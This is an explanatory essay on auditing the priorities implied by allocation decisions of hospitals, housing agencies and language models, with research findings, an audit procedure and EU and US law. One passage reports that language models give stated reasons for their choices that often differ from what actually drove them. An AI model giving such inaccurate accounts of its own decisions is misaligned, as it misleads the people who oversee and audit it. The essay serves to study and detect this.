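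More comparisons can make a ranking more stable, but they don't make the answers less circular. In a simulation with 30 cases, agreement between rankings rose from about 0.55 when each used 20% of the possible comparisons to 1 when each used all of them, while $\zeta$ stayed the same on average. On the real data, the share of circular triads hardly changed with the number of cases, as expected, because the smaller groups were random samples of the larger ones. An auditor can therefore estimate $\zeta$ from 30 households and 435 comparisons before ranking 698 families, which have 243,253 possible pairs.

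Some circular choices are harmless because the statistical method allows for mistakes between nearly tied cases, but too many make the weights meaningless. Suppose three patients would gain the same amount, and a model puts A above B, B above C and C above A. Each patient wins once and loses once, so the best-fitting weights are equal. A model that counted everyone equally, or one that chose at random, would give the same result. If the auditor never asked about C and A, the same model would seem to favour A over B and B over C, and the data would set no upper limit on the strength of those preferences. When an auditor samples 40% of the pairs at random, about 29% of triads will have exactly two of their three comparisons, and only about 6% will have all three.

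The earlier St. Louis rankings show that this kind of instability can change the sign of a fitted weight. Pokharel and colleagues ran a regression on each ranking to find which questionnaire answers had influenced it most. For single adults, Llama's weight on living in a car was slightly positive in one run and slightly negative in the other. An auditor with only one run might have reported living in a car as one of the model's priorities.

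High consistency shows that a model's weights are worth estimating, but not that its priorities are good. A model that always put one ethnic group last would have no circular triads, and its answers would agree perfectly with one another. Pokharel and colleagues say that their measures cannot detect this kind of bias.

### From test prompts to deployed systems

All of these results come from prompts that researchers wrote. Even when the records were real, the answers did not affect who got a kidney or a home. Most of the models are older or much smaller than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to a system that a hospital or housing agency would buy today.

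Evidence is mixed on whether fitted utilities predict anything beyond the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compares the quality of 8,400 pairs of model outputs, with one output in each pair linked to an outcome with a high fitted utility and the other to an outcome with a low one. Blind judging found no reliable difference, and more than half of the pairs were ties. This is evidence against treating the utilities as general motives, but a model could still apply the same priorities whenever somebody asks it to allocate something.

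An auditor could avoid artificial prompts by studying the logs of AI agents that already make choices for people, but it may be unclear from the logs why the agents made those choices. Gupta gives the example of two travellers whose agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. The hotel can't tell from the bookings whether to invest in soundproofing or transport. An allocation log has the same problem if the applicant who would gain most is always the poorest, because the agent could be responding to either fact.

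Gupta tested this with GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano on invented travel and software purchases. The logs recorded only the type of product chosen, in some cases with the context. From them, Gupta calculated 36 ranges for how much more users would value one future improvement than another, and none showed which improvement was better. Even the choices of a simulated agent that always made the best choice were not enough to determine this. In a follow-up, the models reported the user's most important stated preference instead of choosing a product. Gupta could then tell which improvement was better in three of nine comparisons for each model, and in seven of nine using a simple program that read the preferences directly from the input.

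These were users' priorities rather than the models' own. Gupta notes that richer logs might have done better. An audit of an agent that allocates housing would need a log that includes the households the agent passed over, what the prompt said about them and how much each could have gained.

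## What does a gap between stated and implied priorities mean?

Suppose a hospital states that every patient counts equally, but an auditor finds that an intensive care bed raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points for the marginal patient under 50 and by 20 for the marginal older patient. The hospital is acting as if a point of survival counted twice as much for the younger group. It may secretly favour the young, but the table shows six other possible explanations for these figures.

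| Explanation | How it could produce a ratio of 2 | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | Doctors know the true gains and put younger patients first anyway | The ratio stays near 2 after doctors see the true gains, and no other explanation accounts for it |
| Mistaken beliefs | Doctors think both patients gain 20 points | Doctors' own forecasts give a ratio near 1 |
| Proxy target | Software admits anyone with a 90% chance of surviving in intensive care, whether their chance without it is 80% (younger) or 70% (older) | Patients with the same score get the same priority even when their gains differ |
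| Legal or capacity limits | Younger patients need the bed for two days and older ones for four, so both gain 5 points per bed-day | The ratio falls to 1 when the auditor counts bed-days, or leaves out cases that a legal rule decided |
| Human overrides | Software treats both ages alike, but staff move younger patients up | The software's recommendations and the final decisions imply different ratios |
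| Omitted characteristics | The hospital favours parents of small children, who are mostly under 50 | The weight on age shrinks when the auditor lets the weights depend on parenthood |
| No stable objective | Decisions change with the shift or the wording of a prompt | The same cases, presented again, give a different ratio |

Several explanations can be true at once. If doctors mistakenly think the younger patient gains 15 points instead of 10, their beliefs imply a ratio of 20/15, or 1.33. The mistake then accounts for a factor of 1.5, and something else must account for the remaining 1.33.

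The explanations also overlap. Giving priority to parents is a departure from counting everyone equally, so discovering it changes how the auditor should describe the gap, but the gap remains. If the hospital keeps a proxy target after learning its effects, the target starts to look like one of the hospital's values. Staff who override the software may have noticed something the software could not detect, so the auditor needs to know why they overrode it as well as how often.

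Björkegren and colleagues mention that the gap could also arise because policymakers expect people to misreport their circumstances. A housing agency that cares a lot about poverty might give reported income little influence because applicants can hide earnings, and an audit would then show a low weight on the poor. If the agency relies more on income when it can check tax records, distrust of the reports is the more likely explanation.

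### Preferences and beliefs

Economists have also had to separate values from beliefs. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that people care about fairness.

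Manski considers a selfish proposer, who wants as much money as possible, and a fair-minded one, who cares equally about both players' payoffs. Each may hold one of three beliefs about the other player. The table gives their best offers when they have $10 to split.

| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $5 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
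| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $10 | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Four of the six proposers offer exactly half, so an offer of $5 doesn't show whether somebody is fair-minded. With the most pessimistic belief, a selfish proposer who offers $5 has a 50% chance of keeping the other $5, worth $2.50 on average. Offering $2.50 gives a 25% chance of keeping $7.50, worth less than $1.90 on average.

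Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds the assumption implausible in many settings, because decision-makers have as much trouble learning the true effects as researchers do. The assumption can also reverse a conclusion. If young people ignore their own ability when they forecast what college will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. An auditor who treats implied weights as the doctors' preferences likewise assumes that the doctors' expectations are correct.

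Decision theorists have a related problem with bets, which depend both on how likely a person thinks an event is and on how much they would value the money if it happened. Leonard Savage, a founder of the field, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), theorists have since proposed several solutions that use other kinds of data, but none has become standard.

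### Goals and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) extends the problem from beliefs to errors of every kind. It describes a decision-maker as a reward function $R$ (the goal) and a planner $p$, which turns the goal into decisions. The planner includes all the decision-maker's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ (what the decision-maker does in each situation) and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ that satisfies $p(R)=\pi$.

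Suppose two patients compete for one treatment each day, and a clinic always treats the one who would gain more. At least three descriptions fit:

- The clinic wants as much health as possible and always picks the best option for its goal.
- The clinic wants as little health as possible and always picks the worst option for its goal.
- The clinic has no goal and follows a fixed rule.

All three predict the same decision for every possible pair of patients, so collecting more records can't distinguish them. The same problem arises for any decision-maker. Suppose a planner $p$ with goal $R$ produces the decisions $\pi$, and let $-p$ be the planner that does for each goal what $p$ would do for the opposite goal. Then $-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, so the reversed goal fits the decisions exactly as well as the original.

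Choosing the simplest description does not reliably rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. Describing the clinic as trying to do harm and always failing takes only a slightly longer program than describing it as succeeding in doing good, because it just adds two minus signs. Describing the clinic as having no goal takes one of the shortest programs possible, since any description has to reproduce the policy anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, but they offer this only as a conjecture with supporting arguments.

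People still attribute goals to each other every day, and they often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone.

A value audit relies on such assumptions too. The logit model assumes that a case with a larger weighted benefit is more likely to come first, which rules out the clinic that wants to do harm but fails. Few people would object to that assumption, but the model also assumes that errors are random, which is more doubtful because doctors' misjudgements may all be in the same direction.

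### Separating the explanations

One reply is to build particular mistakes into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this for agents that move around a simple grid, and estimates their preferences, false beliefs and biases together. A method that allowed only for random mistakes might conclude that an agent dislikes something it keeps missing because of a bias. The richer model's explanations, which involved false beliefs and strong temptations, were similar to those given by human judges. But a few actions were often consistent with several explanations, and both the judges' answers and the model's estimates reflected this ambiguity.

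An auditor could similarly allow for doctors misjudging every older patient's gain by the same unknown factor. But in the simplest calculation, the decisions depend only on that factor multiplied by the weight doctors give the gain. Doctors who estimate the gain at half its true size and give it full weight therefore make the same decisions as doctors who estimate it correctly and give it half weight. Adding the factor to the model makes this ambiguity explicit, but the auditor still can't tell from the decisions which explanation is right.

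Manski proposes asking people to state their expectations as probabilities. Doctors could write down each patient's chance of survival with and without the bed, ideally before they know who else needs it, so that they cannot adjust the forecast to justify a choice. The auditor would then calculate the weights once with these forecasts and once with the true gains. The auditor would still need the decisions themselves. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) points out that beliefs alone or choices alone are not enough to separate errors in forming a belief from errors in acting on it.

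The hospital could get stronger evidence from an experiment in which it shows the true gains to a random half of its doctors. If the ratio falls from 2 to about 1 for them and stays at 2 for the rest, mistaken beliefs explain the gap. If it stays at 2 for everyone, the doctors may favour younger patients or may not trust the new figures, and a second round of forecasts would show which. In a later review, Manski urges economists to measure how people revise their expectations after unexpected shocks. An auditor could do this without running an experiment when a medical trial produces a surprising result.

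With software, an auditor may also be able to see how the decision was made. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently. She stays in either way, but if she were a program, an auditor could check the code to see whether she stays in when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. This works only if a variable called "chance of winning" actually represents the program's estimate of that chance.

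Language models have no such labelled variables, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that their preferences are easier to inspect than a person's. When a model has to answer "A" or "B", a researcher can read the scores it gives the two answers and treat the difference as a difference in utility. This measures the strength of a preference without repeating the question hundreds of times. On its own, it gives a more precise record of the choice but doesn't separate the model's values from its beliefs. The study also tries to identify parts of the mechanism that turns information into a choice, which could eventually help separate the two.

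### Stated priorities also move

A language model's stated priorities may be no more stable than its decisions. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paired each with concrete scenarios. They asked each general question in ten different wordings. If a model's answers support a principle in nine of the ten wordings but its decisions follow that principle in only half of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4.

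The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Deviation on individual questions ranged from 0, for Gemini on one fairness question, to the maximum of 1, for GPT-4.1 on one risk question. Small changes to a prompt often reversed the choice.

Some of these deviations are not contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks above money when they choose a partner, but in the matching scenario the model plays Peter and picks which of two women he likes. A model can answer one way about people in general and another way as Peter without contradicting itself. Another scenario changes the number of people a self-driving car would hit from one to two, and somebody who would sacrifice one person to save five might reasonably hesitate at two.

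*Mind the Gap* shows that the measured gap depends heavily on which answers models are allowed to give. It ranks 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, by each model's answers to abstract questions and again by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, then compares the two rankings. When models had to choose in both the questions and the dilemmas, agreement between the rankings varied widely from model to model. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could give neutral answers to both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

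The reason is that the rankings leave out neutral answers. In the abstract questions, this removes comparisons where the model has no firm view and would only be breaking a tie. In the dilemmas, some models were neutral almost every time, which left very few choices to rank. The 0.7 therefore describes only the priorities that the model states firmly, and a correlation near zero may reflect a lack of data more than a conflict between stated and implied priorities. An auditor who reports a gap should also report how often the model declined to choose.

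The researchers also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before showing it the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made the Claude models less consistent. An operator can't assume that stating a system's priorities in a prompt will close the gap.

Models are also unreliable about the reasons for single decisions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted weights to one set of choices and used them to predict another. The weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the models named the attribute with the most influence, according to the weights, only 61% of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug attribute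 with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named it.

The 61% match rate probably makes the models look worse than they are. When the weights predict the wrong choice, the attribute they identify supports the option the model rejected, so the model's stated reason will rarely match it. Among the choices the weights predicted correctly, the match rate could be as high as 76% (61 divided by 80.4). The stated reason would still differ from the best statistical explanation in many cases, so an auditor shouldn't take a model's explanation as proof of its priorities.

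Even the "revealed" choices in most of this research are hypothetical, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Given a short and a long version of the same task, they picked the short one more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Choices with real consequences are better evidence, but they may still not predict behaviour elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, outcomes that models had ranked highly did not improve their writing when used as incentives, although urging them to do well did in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

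### Responsible patients and random allocation

A model can agree with people about a case and still allocate differently. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) gave 12 language models a case in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has harmed their own health by smoking, drinking heavily or taking drugs. It tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

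The models and the people held such patients responsible for their behaviour to almost the same degree, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale, but they disagreed about who should get the kidney.

| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

Most models nearly always chose to decide at random. Llama-4-Scout was one of the exceptions, almost always choosing the patient without the habit. The scenario made the medical effects of the habit equal, so a difference in expected benefit is unlikely to explain a preference for that patient. In audit terms, most people gave more weight to the patient without the habit, while most models weighted the two patients equally.

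Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely choose to flip a coin between kidney patients. Hosseini and colleagues got a different result, which held when they reworded the random option. They therefore attribute the difference to their scenario, in which the two patients differ only in a habit that the models decline to act on.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that this is not a gap between what the models say and what they do. The models also rated it unfair to allocate by behaviour (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people), and their choices are consistent with that rating. Their explanations usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility but set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. The choices seem inconsistent only if one expects responsibility to determine who gets treated. Training a model to act on its stated views would not bring it closer to the people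 in the earlier study.

The models gave some weight to responsibility. Those without reasoning chose the patient without the habit 37.4% of the time when the other patient had known the risks, but only 12.6% of the time when that patient could not have known them. People's answers hardly differed between the two cases. The comparison is limited because the people were mostly Western and educated, and the models answered as simulated survey participants, not as assistants in a hospital.

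### Whose statement is the benchmark?

The size and even the direction of a gap can depend on whose priorities the auditor uses as the standard. Suppose a hospital's decisions imply that the same gain in survival counts 1.5 times as much for younger patients as for older ones. This ratio is 1 in the hospital's policy and 2 in a public survey. The decisions then favour younger patients too much by the policy's standard and too little by the public's.

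The operator's own statement is the natural benchmark for judging whether a system does what its operator promised, but it may be too vague to yield a number, or it may contradict itself. *Mind the Gap* cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found contradictions and ambiguities in AI developers' documents describing how their models should behave. When two principles conflict and the document doesn't rank them, almost any decision is consistent with one of them.

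A regulator's benchmark takes precedence where the law settles the matter. If the law forbids a hospital from considering age, a weight of 1.5 on younger patients needs a lawful explanation, whatever the public prefers. But laws mostly rule out certain reasons and allow a wide range of weights.

A public survey, like the one in Mexico, suits a programme that spends public money, but people find it hard to express what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares AI agents that follow a person's written instructions with agents that learn from a few of the person's past choices. It finds that people often misjudged which agent would better match their own decisions, and greatly overestimated the difference. Past choices were often an effective alternative to instructions. But an auditor who also used choices for the benchmark would reintroduce all the problems of inferring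 values from behaviour.

The people affected often know most about the benefits. Patients can tell an auditor whether a year on dialysis is as good as a year with a transplant, which no survival model includes. But they also have a stake in how benefits are counted. Younger patients may favour counting lifetime gains, and older ones may prefer a five-year limit, so an auditor who consults only one group has partly chosen the result. It is safer to use patients' answers to measure benefits and let a wider group decide how much each person's benefit counts.

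### What should change?

A gap justifies changing the system if it remains after the auditor has corrected the benefit estimates and allowed for legal and capacity limits, and if the people entitled to set the priorities stand by what they stated. The remedy depends on the cause. A hospital whose software ranks patients by their chance of survival in intensive care can instead rank them by how much intensive care improves that chance. If the unequal treatment comes from the staff rather than the software, retraining the software would not close the gap.

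If the gap comes from wrong estimates of benefit, the estimates should change and the weights should stay the same. Suppose doctors think intensive care adds 10 points for all older patients, when it really adds 20 for those with pneumonia and 10 for those with injuries. Doubling the weight on older patients would give those with pneumonia the right priority but put those with injuries too high. Correcting only the pneumonia estimate would give both groups the right priority. The wrong estimate may also be the auditor's, in which case the hospital's decisions may have been consistent with its policy all along.

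Sometimes the hospital should change its stated priorities rather than its decisions. "Every patient counts equally" doesn't specify whether to maximise survival per patient or per bed-day. If younger patients come first only because they need the bed for half as long, the hospital can keep its decisions and explain the rule more precisely. But if the hospital really does give younger patients more weight, rewriting its policy to match would defeat the purpose of the audit, because any system could pass that way. Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus on whether a patient's behaviour should affect treatment, so a hospital might also defend priorities that differ from the majority's. One safeguard is to ask people to judge the proposed priorities before they learn which ones the system already follows.

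## What would an auditor need, and who can obtain it?

An auditor who has already seen the implied weights can pick, even unintentionally, the outcomes and the benchmark that make them look good or bad. A workable value audit therefore settles those choices early:

1. Fix the decision and the population, such as which single adults on one city's waiting list get supported housing this year.
2. List the outcomes that may count and the characteristics that may affect the welfare weights.
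3. Obtain the scores, the decisions, the capacity limits and any overrides by staff.
4. Secure a source of benefit estimates, ideally a randomised pilot.
5. Simulate the audit to check that the data could reveal a difference large enough to matter.
6. Fit the weights.
7. Report them with intervals, under several specifications.
8. Compare them with a benchmark chosen before step 6.

In their guide to auditing, Kasy and Abebe also put the choice of outcomes and population before any analysis. The population matters because people can miss out before the allocation rule is applied. If outreach workers sign up half as many people from one neighbourhood as from another, an audit of the waiting list could still find equal weights for both.

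Writing down the specifications in advance also makes it harder to find favouritism by chance. If an auditor tries 20 unrelated specifications on a programme that weights two groups equally, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference at the usual 5% level. Specifications that use the same data are related, so the chance is lower but still well above 5%.

The records in step 3 have to show who was eligible for each place. Suppose a waiting list has 100 veterans and 900 other people, who would all gain equally from a home. The housing agency has 100 homes. A funder has reserved 30 of them for veterans, and the agency draws lots for the rest. About 35 veterans and 65 other people get a home, which is 35% of the veterans and 7% of the others. An auditor who doesn't know about the reserved homes will conclude that the agency strongly favours veterans, although the funder made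 that choice.

For step 4, the model that estimates benefits should not use the score under audit. Björkegren and colleagues left the poverty score out of theirs because an error in it could affect both the estimated benefits and the ranking. They also checked that each household cost about the same to treat. In their main sample, 99.2% of households received a payment within 25 pesos of the maximum.

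The simulation in step 5 can prevent an expensive experiment that is unlikely to give an answer. The auditor invents a population with known weights, generates noisy benefit estimates and an allocation, runs the full analysis, and repeats this many times. Suppose the marginal patients gain 2 months of healthy life in one group and 3 in another, so the true ratio of the weights is 1.5. If healthy life has a standard deviation of 12 months, a trial with 4,000 patients would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 20,000.

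In step 7, the auditor should say which choices change the result. For example, the auditor might report that in 11 of 12 specifications the weight on older patients was below 1, and that the exception counted benefits over a lifetime instead of five years. Readers can then judge whether the exception is the more sensible measure.

If the weights turn out to be unacceptable, the auditor can estimate what a different rule would achieve. Kasy and Abebe give a formula for this:

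$$\Delta\nu = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta w(x_i)\,n(x_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the population whose cases the algorithm decides, and $\Delta w(x_i)$ is the change in person $i$'s chance of treatment. $n(x_i)$ is the effect of treating that person on whatever the auditor wants to improve, such as average income or equality, and the $n$ in the fraction is the number of people in the data. Suppose an algorithm decides housing for 2% of a city's residents. Getting a home would give half of them 8 months of stable housing each and the other half 3 months each. A new version of the algorithm would raise the first group's chance of a home by 10 percentage points and lower the second group's by 10 points. The average gain from the new version would be 0.25 months per case, or 0.005 months per resident of the city.

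### What Los Angeles policymakers said

Few agencies keep all the records that these steps require. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 people who shape housing policy in Los Angeles about whether an AI system should help match people with housing. Los Angeles has about 75,000 homeless people and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them already occupied.

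Most of the policymakers were open to the idea if people stayed involved in the decisions. Ten had mixed feelings beforehand, and only one was negative throughout. By the end, five had become more positive according to the table of responses, though the text says four. The interviewer, an AI specialist, showed them the expected gains from a system that two of the researchers had helped to develop, so the presentation may explain some of their enthusiasm.

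But they called the records "horrible", "messy" and often inaccurate. Three said that applicants or caseworkers inflated the answers to the VI-SPDAT vulnerability questionnaire because a higher score could lead to housing. One pointed out that the database does not record the exact disability, so an auditor could not tell a client with a prosthetic leg from one with schizophrenia, although their caseworkers could. The same policymaker said that staff had to house a particular client if a politician asked them to, whatever the client's score. Without a record of such requests, an auditor might attribute these decisions to a characteristic the clients shared.

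The most serious gap for a value audit is in outcome data. One policymaker said that staff mark a client as housed, but that little data shows whether the placement was good for the client. An auditor could not estimate benefits from such records, however many placements they contained.

The policymakers also disagreed about the benchmark. Johnston and colleagues showed them two versions of the system, each of which would help about 300 more people leave homelessness. The first gave every racial group the same chance of supportive housing, and the second gave every group the same chance of leaving homelessness. One policymaker preferred equal access to housing because past discrimination might have distorted the data on outcomes. Another objected that not everybody needs supportive housing.

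Johnston and colleagues recommend regular audits of any such system, more than two years of follow-up both for people who receive help and for people who don't, and a record of how often staff follow the system's suggestions. An agency that did this would have much of what steps 3 and 4 require, but it would still need some overlap between the people it helped and those it didn't.

### What can an auditor learn with less access?

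An auditor without full records can still answer narrower questions.

| Available access | What the auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and outcomes, but no scores | Whether one group faces a stricter standard, and sometimes approximate weights | How cases ranked within the treated and untreated groups |
| Scores, but no outcomes | How much each characteristic raises a case's priority, and which benefits would justify equal weights | How much people really benefit |
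| Queries only | How the system ranks invented cases | Which cases occur in practice, and how staff use the results |

An auditor who has decisions but no scores cannot use a regression discontinuity design and will find it hard to identify the marginal cases. Missing scores can also change the results, as in the Mexican audit, where the weight on indigenous households changed sign when the analysis used only eligibility.

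An auditor who has scores but no outcome data can still infer priorities by using evidence about benefits from elsewhere, though that evidence may not apply. Suppose a housing score gives 4 points for a chronic illness and 2 for each year of homelessness. A chronically ill person who has just lost their home then ties with a healthy person who has been homeless for two years. If benefits to both people count equally, the tie is justified only if a home would help them equally. If research from another city shows that a home helps the ill person twice as much, the tie implies that each unit of benefit to the healthy person has twice the weight.

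An auditor who can query the system can change one characteristic at a time, which would have exposed the cancer error in the UK liver score without any patient records. But the auditor should compare some answers with real decisions, because the queried version may differ from the one in use.

An auditor of a public programme may need only a published rule and a trial from elsewhere. VoxDev suggests that a local NGO could audit a proposed vaccine allocation without the government's permission and bring the results to a public hearing. The NGO could do this before anyone received a vaccine, when the rule would be easiest to change.

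### What the law requires

The rules below mainly help an auditor learn what a system is meant to do and, in some cases, obtain data. None of them requires an operator to estimate per-case benefits or calculate implied weights.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria. Platforms must also explain the relative importance of these parameters but don't have to list every one, according to *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. A platform could probably comply by writing that predicted replies matter more than predicted likes, without giving the numbers or saying whether readers benefit from replies.

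Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the company complies with the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to society. They may therefore examine harm from a feed, but the Act doesn't require them to work out whose interests the ranking favours.

Outside researchers have a separate route to internal data from these platforms, which they have been able to apply for since 29 October 2025 (European Commission, *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms*, 2025). The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so an auditor would have to present the question as one about, for example, harm to users' mental health. The detailed rules mention the results of A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a service, among the data that researchers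 could request (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, 2025). Such a test could provide an estimate of benefit if the platform measured users' wellbeing as well as their clicks.

Applicants must belong to a research institution and be independent of commercial interests, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains. A campaign group that does no research would have to work with a university. The regulator in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland, makes the final decision. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants to check first whether publicly accessible data would be enough. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers with experience of the policy discussions, reports that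 significant barriers to access remained in practice.

Hospitals and benefit offices come under a different law, the EU's AI Act. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they triage emergency patients or if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Developers will have to document what these systems are designed to optimise and build in automatic logs. Public authorities will have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. The documentation could quickly reveal a poor proxy. If the developers of the American care-management algorithm had been required to state that it was designed to predict cost, a regulator could have asked why cost was a good measure of need.

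A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including these two, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Triage software that counts as a medical device may come under the later date. Regulators will be able to get the documentation on request, but the Act gives researchers no general right to see it. A points score that officials wrote by hand would probably fall outside the Act.

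In the United States, the federal regulation on organ transplantation addresses benefit more directly. It requires allocation policies to seek the best use of donated organs and avoid futile transplants, and it allows researchers to request transplant data. But "best use" doesn't specify whether a year of life for one patient should count as much as a year for another.

### Who supplies the benefit estimates?

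If a regulator required value audits, operators would have a strong incentive to influence the benefit estimates. In the earlier hospital example, the marginal patients gain 10 percentage points of survival if they are under 50 and 20 if they are older, which implies a ratio of 2. If the hospital supplies a model that predicts gains of 18 and 20 points, the ratio falls to 1.11, even though the hospital has not changed any decisions.

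An operator can always make its weights look equal by presenting its own priority score as its estimate of benefit. Cases then rank in order of "benefit", as they would under equal weights. An auditor therefore learns nothing from inverting the UK liver score with the score's own predictions.

Even an honest operator may have several defensible models, which differ in how long they follow patients or which outcomes they count, and choose the one that gives the most comfortable answer. An operator might also decide not to measure benefits at all, because a pilot could produce evidence for critics or a lawsuit. A regulator could weaken that incentive by publishing the full range of weights consistent with the available data. A hospital with nothing to hide would then have a reason to run a pilot and narrow the range.

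The best safeguard is to have somebody else estimate the benefits, preferably before seeing the ranking. Who pays them also matters. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms pay their own auditors, but the Act bars fees that depend on the result and limits how many years in a row the same firm can audit a platform. Similar rules would suit a value audit, although an auditor who hopes to be rehired may still be reluctant to upset the client.

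If only the operator has the expertise to build the model, a regulator can test it on results from a random part of a pilot that the operator never sees. These held-back data must include comparable patients with and without the treatment. Suppose the hospital's model predicts a gain of 20 points for both age groups, but the held-back data show gains of 12 for younger patients and 20 for older ones. The implied ratio is then 1.67 instead of 1.

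An auditor also needs to repeat the audit after the system is updated. For example, an audit of X's August feed would soon have been out of date. Refitting the weights with the old benefit estimates takes little work, but the auditor needs new outcome data if the treatment or its applicants have changed.
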